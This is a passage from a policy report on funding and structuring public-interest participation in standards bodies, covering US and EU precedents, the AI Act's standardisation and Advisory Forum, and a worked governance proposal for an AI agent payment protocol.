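American agencies tried paying for public participation in the 1970s. A 1975 law allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to pay the lawyers' fees, expert witness fees and other costs of people who took part in making its rules. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard and that the agency needed to hear to decide fairly, and they had to show they could not afford to take part. Congress capped the payments at $1 million a year. No more than a quarter could go to businesses the rule would regulate or to their representatives, a smaller share than SBS receives in Europe.

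Business groups and their allies in Congress complained that the money went to a small circle of organisations that mostly agreed with the FTC's staff. The complaint was partly true, but the pattern was hard to avoid because companies that opposed a rule could generally pay their own lawyers. The scheme then suffered from a backlash against the FTC, which outraged broadcasters, advertisers and food companies in 1978 by proposing to restrict television advertising to children. Congress curbed the agency's powers in 1980 and tightened the rules on payments, which stopped soon afterwards. It repealed the provision in 1994.

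Several other agencies had even less protection because they set up similar payments without a specific law behind them. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority to make such payments. The EU's grants are safer because they rest on a regulation, but a European campaign against red tape could still hurt them if it treated advocates as part of the problem.

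California's scheme has lasted much longer. Since the 1980s, groups that represent customers before the state's utilities commission, for example when an electricity company asks to raise its prices, have been able to claim their costs. A group has to show that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship, and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. A contribution can be substantial even if the commission adopted only part of the group's argument. The utility pays the award and recovers it through customers' bills. Awards total millions of dollars in a typical year, and an established group such as The Utility Reform Network can receive several hundred thousand dollars for one large case.

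This directly addresses the problem Olson identified. Nobody has to persuade millions of customers to contribute, because every customer pays a tiny amount through the bill. Even $10 million a year would cost each of the state's roughly 39 million residents only about 25 cents. Because payment depends on contribution, customers also don't pay for seat holders who stay silent, like those Kirikos counted at ICANN.

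The scheme has drawbacks too. Groups receive their money after the decision, often long after, so a new organisation without savings can't easily take part. The commission also judges how useful its own critics were. The scheme needs a written decision with reasons, which the group can compare with its submissions. A public mailing list or MCP's proposal process would provide much of the evidence for this comparison, but JTC 21 would have to open its minutes and working drafts, at least to whoever assessed the claims.

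Britain relies more on volunteers. Its national standards body, BSI, runs a Consumer and Public Interest Network, whose origins go back to a 1951 women's advisory committee. BSI recruits members of the public, trains them, pays their expenses and places them on technical committees with the same standing as other members. This is cheap, and a volunteer who has struggled with a badly designed pushchair may notice what its manufacturer overlooked. Work on a subject such as AI is harder for volunteers because it requires technical knowledge and many hours each month. The British AI committee has attracted hardly any civil-society members.

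### What it would cost to cover one committee

The next table gives an example budget for JTC 21 to show how much participation the European grants could fund. All its quantities are assumptions. In this example, one organisation closely follows all five of JTC 21's working groups, follows the international committee, SC 42, less closely, and takes part in mirror committees in ten countries.

| Task | Assumption | Days a year |
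|---|---|---|
| Five JTC 21 working groups | For each, 40 calls of two hours, plus three hours of reading, drafting and talking to other experts for every hour on a call | 200 |
| JTC 21 plenaries | Two, each taking five days with travel | 10 |
| SC 42 | Five groups at half the effort | 100 |
| SC 42 plenaries | Two, each taking five days with travel | 10 |
| Mirror committees | Ten countries at 12 days each | 120 |
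| **Total** | | **440** |

If a full-time employee can spend 200 days a year on this work, the organisation needs 2.2 people. At €600 a day, including salary, taxes and office costs, they would cost €264,000. Another €10,000 for travel brings the total to €274,000.

That is 20% of ANEC's average grant, which covers every product and service its members buy, and 75% of ETUC's. These shares depend heavily on the daily rate. ANEC notes that many organisations have no AI expert on staff and have to hire one from outside. At €1,000 a day the total would be €450,000, a third of ANEC's grant and more than ETUC's.

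The four organisations could divide the work to save money, but they would sometimes want different clauses. A trade union might ask for workers to have a say before an employer installs a monitoring system, while a small software firm might object to the delay.

Covering the full range of standards is the harder problem. EU law relies on about 3,400 CEN and CENELEC documents, according to ECOS. If a fifth of these come up for review each year, the grants come to roughly €6,200 per document. That is enough for about ten days of work at €600 a day, split among four organisations. The grants also have to pay for other standards, policy work and publicity.

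Matching industry's effort would cost much more than simple coverage. Corporate Europe Observatory's incomplete list included 54 company employees. If each gave one day a week for 40 weeks, they would work 2,160 days a year, almost five times as many as in the example. Paying advocates for the same number of days would cost about €1.3 million, nearly a third of all four grants combined, for one committee. But where committees decide by consensus, advocates don't need to match every engineer.

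A similar sum would achieve more in the bodies that govern agent protocols. Associate membership of the Agentic AI Foundation is free, so almost the whole cost would be staff time, which the European grants are not designed to cover. One technologist at the same daily rate would cost €120,000 a year and could read MCP's proposals, write some, and follow one or two other bodies.

### Who pays, who chooses and who decides

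Paid advocates may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them. In its comments on the evaluation, ANEC (2025) said that the paperwork attached to EU money kept increasing, and that it had to accept this because it had no other source of funding. ANEC may also need to oppose its main funder, for example over whether to cite a weak standard. So far it has been willing to criticise the Commission, whose reliance on outside consultants it challenged by calling for a permanent assessment team, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has held back other criticisms.

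Longer grants and a second source of income would help. California separates the roles a little by making the utility pay while the regulator decides. A levy on sales of standards might work similarly, but the move to free access is about to reduce those sales. Companies could also pay into a fund that an independent board distributes, provided they had no say in which advocates received the money.

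People also ask who chose these representatives. Shoppers did not vote for ANEC's expert, and most have never heard of ANEC. The mandate in Annex III comes from national organisations in at least 18 countries, which could in principle withdraw it. This is weak consent, but the vendors' engineers have no mandate from the public. ICANN's 2000 election suggests that a direct vote would cost much more and favour whoever could mobilise an email list.

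A more serious gap is that some people have no organisation to give a mandate. KAN observes that a standard may affect parts of civil society that fit none of the four categories (consumers, workers, small firms and the environment). A trade union may cover job applicants, but people whom a police camera picks out of a crowd don't clearly belong to any of the four. Groups such as Equinet and 5Rights have taken part in JTC 21 outside these categories, and the Commission has given separate grants to help civil society and small firms join. The scheme's categories date from 2012, and it should probably have a way to add new ones.

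Professional advocates can also grow distant from the public. Someone who spends ten years in standards committees learns what the other experts will accept, and may stop asking for anything else. BSI's volunteers are closer to ordinary users but have less time to read 100-page drafts, so the two groups could work together. In the IETF's work on location trackers, the advocates were useful because their organisation dealt with victims of domestic violence. A grant could require similar contact with the people affected, such as testing a consent screen on 200 people before arguing about its wording, but the budget above leaves no money for that.

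The hardest objection is that a seat without a vote makes a decision look more legitimate even though advocates couldn't change it. Standards bodies can point to ANEC's presence as proof that consumers took part, even if ANEC lost every argument. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that EU law bar standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. If BEUC is right that committees shouldn't make these choices, paying advocates to take part may help to legitimise the practice.

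As long as the AI Act depends on standards, others will write them if civil-society groups stay away. ANEC took part in work on EN 18286 from the beginning, and BEUC itself worked with ANEC to bring more civil-society groups into AI standardisation. Advocates can take part without endorsing the process if they publish their objections and don't let anyone count their attendance as agreement, although the committee's confidentiality rules make this difficult.

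A vote would not solve much on its own. One vote for each of the four organisations, beside the weighted votes of 34 countries, would decide only close results. The EFF had a vote at the W3C and still lost over EME. KAN proposes considering a stronger power, a veto for societal groups on standards that particularly affect them. This would change the bargaining immediately, because companies that wanted the presumption of conformity would have to win the advocates' agreement. But it would also let one small organisation, dependent on a Commission grant, hold up a standard that thousands of firms are waiting for. If it used the veto often, the Commission might write its own specifications instead, and governments might end the grant, as Congress ended the FTC's payments. A veto limited to clauses on fundamental rights would be easier to defend.

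Industry's remaining worry is that more participants will make slow committees slower, because each new expert can raise objections that the group must answer under consensus. But in AI, advocates don't seem to have caused the worst delays, and funded seats would slightly relieve the shortage of experts that the Commission's representatives blamed for them. Objections are also easier to resolve early. If an advocate points out in the first month that a definition of risk leaves out the people harmed, the group changes a paragraph, but if the Commission finds the same fault in the finished standard, the group may have to rewrite the document.

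## Which other rules can protect users who do not take part?

Grants pay for an advocate to attend, but a committee's rules determine how easily companies with more experts can outvote or outlast that advocate. Some remedies change those rules. Others let someone outside the committee reject or replace what it writes, which can protect users even when no one on the committee represents them.

### Limits on each interest

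The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits the organisations that write American standards. Its rules cover the balance of interests on the committee that votes on a standard. Each member belongs to an interest category, typically producer, user or general interest, and the organisation writing the standard can add others, such as consumers, labour or insurers. By long-standing custom, no category should hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other. If a committee is out of balance, the organisation has to look for more members. ANSI also prohibits dominance, meaning influence so strong that other views don't get fair consideration.

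Accredited developers had until 9 March to confirm that they followed the 2025 edition of these rules, and ANSI (2026) warned that missing the deadline could jeopardise their accreditation. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) applies the rules to committees that write standards on radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. AARST says no category of members should make up more than a third of a committee, and it limits committee size so that members can decide in reasonable time.

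The effect of a one-third limit depends on who defines the categories. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people in JTC 21, 78 of them from companies and consultancies. If those 78 formed one category, only 32 could stay unless 91 more people joined from elsewhere. If consultants had their own category, only 10 of the 54 people from companies would have to leave. Splitting the companies into sellers and buyers of AI might satisfy the limit without anybody leaving.

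The label "user" is also misleading here, because in many ANSI committees it means an organisation that buys the product, such as a hospital. A committee on agent payments made up of agent companies, shops and banks could look balanced without including anyone who speaks for shoppers. ANSI's rules also don't require a test for dominance unless someone affected complains in writing, and people who have never heard of the committee won't complain.

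A balanced committee also achieves little if another vote can overturn its decisions. In 1980, an expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law, approved a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that they had got around its rules but hadn't broken them. A plastics company sued one of the steel pipe makers, and a jury put the plastics company's lost profits at $3.8 million. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the steel pipe maker wasn't immune from antitrust law. Shoppers who each lose two dollars to a bad clause are much less likely than a company with losses that large to find a lawyer who will take their case.

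A simpler rule counts companies under common ownership as one. The W3C gives related members one vote to share, and the IETF limits how many members of its nominating committee may have the same employer. In JTC 21, a rule like this could have limited the influence of the seven experts who shared a line manager. It might also limit how many national delegations one company's employees can lead. At MCP, at least three of the eight lead and core maintainers work for Anthropic, so even a limit of one-third per employer would require a change in who holds those roles.

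Counting each company once wouldn't have changed the vote on EME, because Google already had one vote, the same as a charity. The rule also doesn't cover consultants unless the committee knows who pays them.

### Disclosure of employers and clients

A committee can publish its members' employers, its consultants' clients, its minutes and its drafts. The IETF's public lists and ICANN's declarations of interest let outside researchers count who takes part. JTC 21 publishes much less. The Commission had argued that data protection and copyright both prevented wide publication of the minutes, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry in September 2025.

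The privacy argument against publishing names has some legal support. In 2010, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to withhold the names of some people who had attended a meeting about beer imports, because the company asking for them had not shown why it needed them. Publishing names can also expose people to pressure, for example when an academic opposes a police force's preferred wording on face recognition. But a committee can make consent to publication a condition of joining. It can also publish the number of experts from each employer without naming anyone, although a small firm's only expert would be easy to identify.

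Copyright is a better reason to restrict access to draft standards than to minutes, because there is no market for minutes. If harmonised standards became free to access, as the Commission proposed in October, copyright would be a weaker reason to restrict drafts too. A standards body would still have a reason to control drafts of standards it sells outside the EU.

Firms that lobby the EU institutions for clients already have to list those clients in a public register, so there is a precedent for requiring consultants to name theirs, though they may object that their contracts are confidential. Lawyers are a harder case because a professional duty may prevent them from naming a client, and ICANN's declaration form has allowed people to state this.

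Disclosure would have settled most of the disagreement over whether industry has a majority in JTC 21. At the W3C, it would have let customers see how companies voted on EME. It would also supply the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. But it wouldn't have kept the price caps on .org, because the proposed contract and the thousands of objections were already public. Disclosure helps absent users only if a journalist, researcher or official reads the records and can act on them.

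### Formal objections by governments

Under the European Union's 2012 Regulation, a national government or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the law, either before or after the Commission cites the standard. The Commission consults a committee of national governments and can then refuse the citation, restrict it to part of the text or withdraw it. The Commission must publish its decisions, and the European Commission's *Notification system* describes the page where it does so.

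The clearest precedent is a safety standard for diggers and similar machines. In 2015, the Commission cited the standard but excluded its clause on what the driver can see. A manufacturer can still follow that clause, but doing so no longer counts as proof that the machine meets the law on visibility. The people most at risk were those working or walking nearby, who had not bought the machine and whom the driver might not see. People in a crowd scanned by a police camera are in a similar position, so a government could make the same sort of objection on their behalf.

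The procedure has large gaps. Individuals and consumer groups can't start it themselves, so they must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. An objector has to show that a standard falls short of the law's requirements, not merely that a better one was possible. The process takes time, and companies can rely on the standard in the meantime. Orgalim, the engineering industry's association, has asked for smoother handling of objections for its own reasons. EN 18286 took legal effect only in October 2026, so governments have had little time to examine it in use. Nobody can object this way to MCP or UCP, because no law gives those protocols a presumption of conformity that the Commission could remove.

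### Rules written by the Commission

The Commission can also replace a missing or inadequate standard with a common specification, a technical document that it adopts itself. A product that follows one gets the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), counts ten EU laws that already provide for them. The common specifications that the Commission adopted for medical tests in 2022 state how many blood samples the maker of an HIV test must try it on and how accurate the test must be. EN 18286 sets no such threshold for AI.

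For high-risk AI, Article 41 of the AI Act sets two conditions for the Commission to adopt common specifications, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed the deadline, ignored the request's terms or done too little about fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not already cite a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one there within a reasonable period.

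Because of the second condition, once the Commission has cited a weak standard, it must withdraw the citation before it can write a better one. EN 18286 has therefore probably closed this route for quality management, unless a formal objection reopens it. The route is still open in principle for bias and data quality, although JTC 21 is working on standards for both.

Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, have worked on AI standards and want the Commission to use this power more often. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their two-track proposal.

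| | First track | Second track |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the drafting | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | The Commission, through common specifications |
| Main purpose | Making products work together, or minimum protection of health and safety | Settling conflicts between a provider and the people its product affects |
| Level of political dispute | Usually low | Often high |
| An example for AI agents | The format of a signed purchase record | How long an agent may keep spending without asking again |

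The first three rows follow Yeung and Shaw, and the agent examples extend their idea. Yeung and Shaw argue that the present process lacks public scrutiny and that companies with more resources can use it to weaken protections. When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung saw a chance for the Commission to step in with a more open process. She and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out which standards belong on which track. This would be difficult because many standards, including any on bias, mix engineering questions with political ones.

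Common specifications might not be drafted openly either. Kommerskollegium notes that the process for harmonised standards includes consultation and the participation of small firms and consumers, but nobody has settled who would draft common specifications or whom the drafters would consult. It wants the Commission to use them only in exceptional cases. If officials relied on private workshops with AI companies, as they partly did for the code of practice on general-purpose models, users could have less access than ANEC has in JTC 21.

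Industry's first argument against common specifications is that experts in AI standards are already scarce, and the Commission would need more of them to write a full specification than it does to check one. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a public benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. This would spread the work, but the institute would need time to recruit staff.

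It isn't clear whether the Commission or a standards committee would be faster. The Commission can act when a committee is stuck, but it would often start late, on a subject that experts have already found difficult. Under the AI Act's preamble, it should consider whether a delay comes from the technical complexity of a standard before it steps in (Springlex (2024)).

The other main objection concerns international trade. ITIF's *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that China and Japan held back their own firms by using local standards, and predicts the same for Europe. Kommerskollegium adds that World Trade Organization rules require technical regulations to build on international standards. Since March 2024, copyright disputes have prevented the Commission from citing new standards derived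 from ISO and IEC texts, which gives it another reason to write its own. Separate standards do raise costs for manufacturers that export. But if JTC 21 had followed the international text closely, it would have adopted a definition of risk that leaves out people harmed by the product.

The Commission seems to be moving towards wider use of common specifications anyway. It has proposed extending them to sixteen more directives and regulations, and its October 2026 proposal describes them as a targeted fallback. Clearer standardisation requests may achieve much of what Yeung and Shaw want with less effort. ANEC asks for them in a position paper published by CEN-CENELEC, so that technical work follows political decisions. The Commission could, for example, set the maximum acceptable gap between men and women in its request for a standard on recruitment software, and leave the method of measurement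 to engineers. Officials would then have to defend the number in public, which may be why requests rarely include one.

None of this reaches the checkout of a shopping agent, since EU consumer contract law does not provide for common specifications.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created an advisory forum for the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members and, among the commercial members, between small and larger firms. The Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The forum also has five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

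Only 36 of the 174, or about 21%, represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL provides legal support to non-profits, and its employee Karolina Iwanska sits on the Forum. This figure isn't enough to determine whether the Commission has met the balance requirement. The non-commercial share could be higher, because universities also count as non-commercial and some are public bodies, or lower, because a trade association can register as a non-profit. Civil society made up 9% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found in JTC 21, though the categories don't match exactly.

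The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission took about nine months to choose the members. Meanwhile, EU institutions discussed the guidelines on high-risk systems and the amendments that postponed the Act's deadlines. *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says those amendments were discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

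The Forum first met on 19 June. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's Brussels office, represents the non-commercial side, and an executive of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata represents the commercial side. Members then split into groups to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, on which the Commission's AI Office may want advice (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Small groups are probably unavoidable, because giving each of 174 people five minutes would take more than fourteen hours.

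The Forum has few powers. It writes opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks, as the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* explains, and must publish a report each year. Most usefully, the Commission must consult it on requests for standards and on draft common specifications. But the Commission made its main request for AI standards before the Forum existed, so members had no chance to ask for clearer thresholds. The Forum's advice on common specifications will also include the views of CEN and CENELEC, whose own standards those specifications would replace.

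The Forum could still prevent some failures. For example, members could ask that a request state which definition of risk applies before engineers start arguing about it. The Forum couldn't have stopped ICANN from removing the .org price caps, because ICANN's board heard plenty of advice and wasn't obliged to follow it. By December 2026, the Forum had met twice and spent most of that time getting organised, so it is too early to judge its influence on any text.

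### Panels chosen by lot

A panel of ordinary people can test whether advocates are right about what users want. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. From those who accept, they select a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education, and pay members for their time. The group hears and questions witnesses from opposing sides, discusses the options with trained facilitators and writes recommendations. The sponsor then says which ones it will follow.

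Belgium held a panel on AI in 2024, when it chaired the meetings of EU governments. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends and gave their report to the government. They generally saw AI as useful but wanted it to support human decisions instead of replacing them. A committee would struggle to turn such general advice into a clause.

Narrower questions produce more usable answers. In 2019, British researchers and the country's data protection regulator ran two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 people selected to reflect the wider population. Over five days, each jury considered whether it would accept a less accurate AI system in exchange for an explanation of its decisions. In medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, jurors mostly preferred accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The regulator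 used the results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to take the setting into account.

That is a regulator, however, and no standards body appears to have changed an AI standard because of a citizens' panel. The closest attempt for agents may be a forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in 2025 with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal, but there is no public sign that it has changed a protocol.

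Choosing a panel by lottery solves one problem that ICANN's election had. Employers in Japan could email thousands of staff and tell them to register for the election, but they can't arrange for their staff to be drawn in a lottery. A panel could also help when advocates disagree, as they do in the IETF's work on AI Preferences.

Most people invited to join a panel decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested or trusting. Whoever frames the question and chooses the witnesses has a lot of influence. Panels also disband, so no member is there when engineers revise the text a year later.

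### A worked proposal for an agent protocol

Suppose a new foundation runs a payment protocol for agents. Its maintainers decide ordinary technical changes. A change goes to a separate committee if it affects when an agent must ask permission, what the system records, how a person withdraws access or who bears the loss from a mistake. This is a small version of Yeung and Shaw's two tracks. Any member can ask for a change to go to the committee, so maintainers can't avoid the committee by calling a change technical.

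The committee has 15 seats: five for companies that make agents or run platforms, five for shops and banks, and five for consumer, disability and similar groups. Companies under common ownership count as one, and the foundation pays the members in the last five seats. Every member declares their employer and any client with a stake in the outcome. The committee publishes each draft and names the organisation that asked for each change.

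If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, or 10 out of 15, the two business groups can pass it without any support from the user groups. The foundation therefore also requires at least two votes from each group of five.

Suppose a maintainer proposes that an advance permission to spend should last 30 days by default instead of one day, to make repeat grocery orders easier.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
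| Agent makers and platforms | 5 | 0 |
| Shops and banks | 4 | 1 |
| Consumer and similar groups | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** |

The change has two-thirds of the votes but fails, because only one member of the third group supports it. The committee gets 90 days to find a compromise, such as 30 days for groceries only, with a monthly limit and a reminder before each order. If it can't agree, a panel of 40 people chosen by lot hears both sides and decides between the two texts. The committee must accept the panel's decision unless 12 members, again including two from each group, vote against it and publish their reasons.

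The panel also addresses the problem that defeated Do Not Track. Without the panel, four votes in any group could keep the existing text in place indefinitely. In this case that text protects shoppers, but agent makers could also use four votes to block a proposal for a readable history of an agent's actions.

The cost would be modest, at about $360,000 a year, or 13% of the $2.8 million that the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members pay each year. The five funded members would cost $210,000 if each worked 60 days a year at $700 a day. Paying 40 panel members $200 a day for four days would cost $32,000, and recruitment, facilitators, witnesses and travel might cost another $118,000. All these costs except the Platinum fees are assumptions, and a year with several panels would cost more.

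Finally, the foundation's charter lets a consumer protection authority send any of these decisions back once, with reasons. The change cannot take effect until the committee answers. The independent review of ICANN came more than three years after ICANN removed the .org price caps, so the power to pause a decision could matter more than the power to criticise it.

| Part of the proposal | Closest existing practice | What remains untested |
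|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups | ANSI's limits on interest categories | Whether the limits produce better software protocols for consumers |
| Two votes needed from each group | ICANN's separate majorities in two houses | Using the rule to protect users; at ICANN it mainly protects registries and registrars |
| Declared employers and clients | ICANN's declarations of interest | Whether agent companies would name their consultants |
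| Panel that settles a deadlock | Panels that advise governments and regulators | Giving a panel power over the wording of a protocol |
| Decision sent back by a public authority | Formal objections to harmonised standards | Whether authorities would accept the role, and have staff for it |

Nobody has tried the whole combination, and companies could respond by leaving. Four companies have already bypassed the IETF's AI Preferences group with their own signal. MCP's licence would let companies that leave take a copy of the protocol.

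Companies would need a reason to stay in a body that gives consumer groups a say over its rules. American law already offers two weak ones. Federal agencies must prefer standards from bodies with open, balanced procedures where practical, though they can still use others. A 2004 law also limits the antitrust damages that standards developers may have to pay if they follow such procedures and notify the authorities. Large customers could add a stronger reason by making consumer groups' involvement a condition of their contracts. A bank that refunds disputed purchases might well prefer a protocol whose permission rules consumer groups have already agreed to. A foundation could start the committee on permission rules alone before giving it all four subjects.
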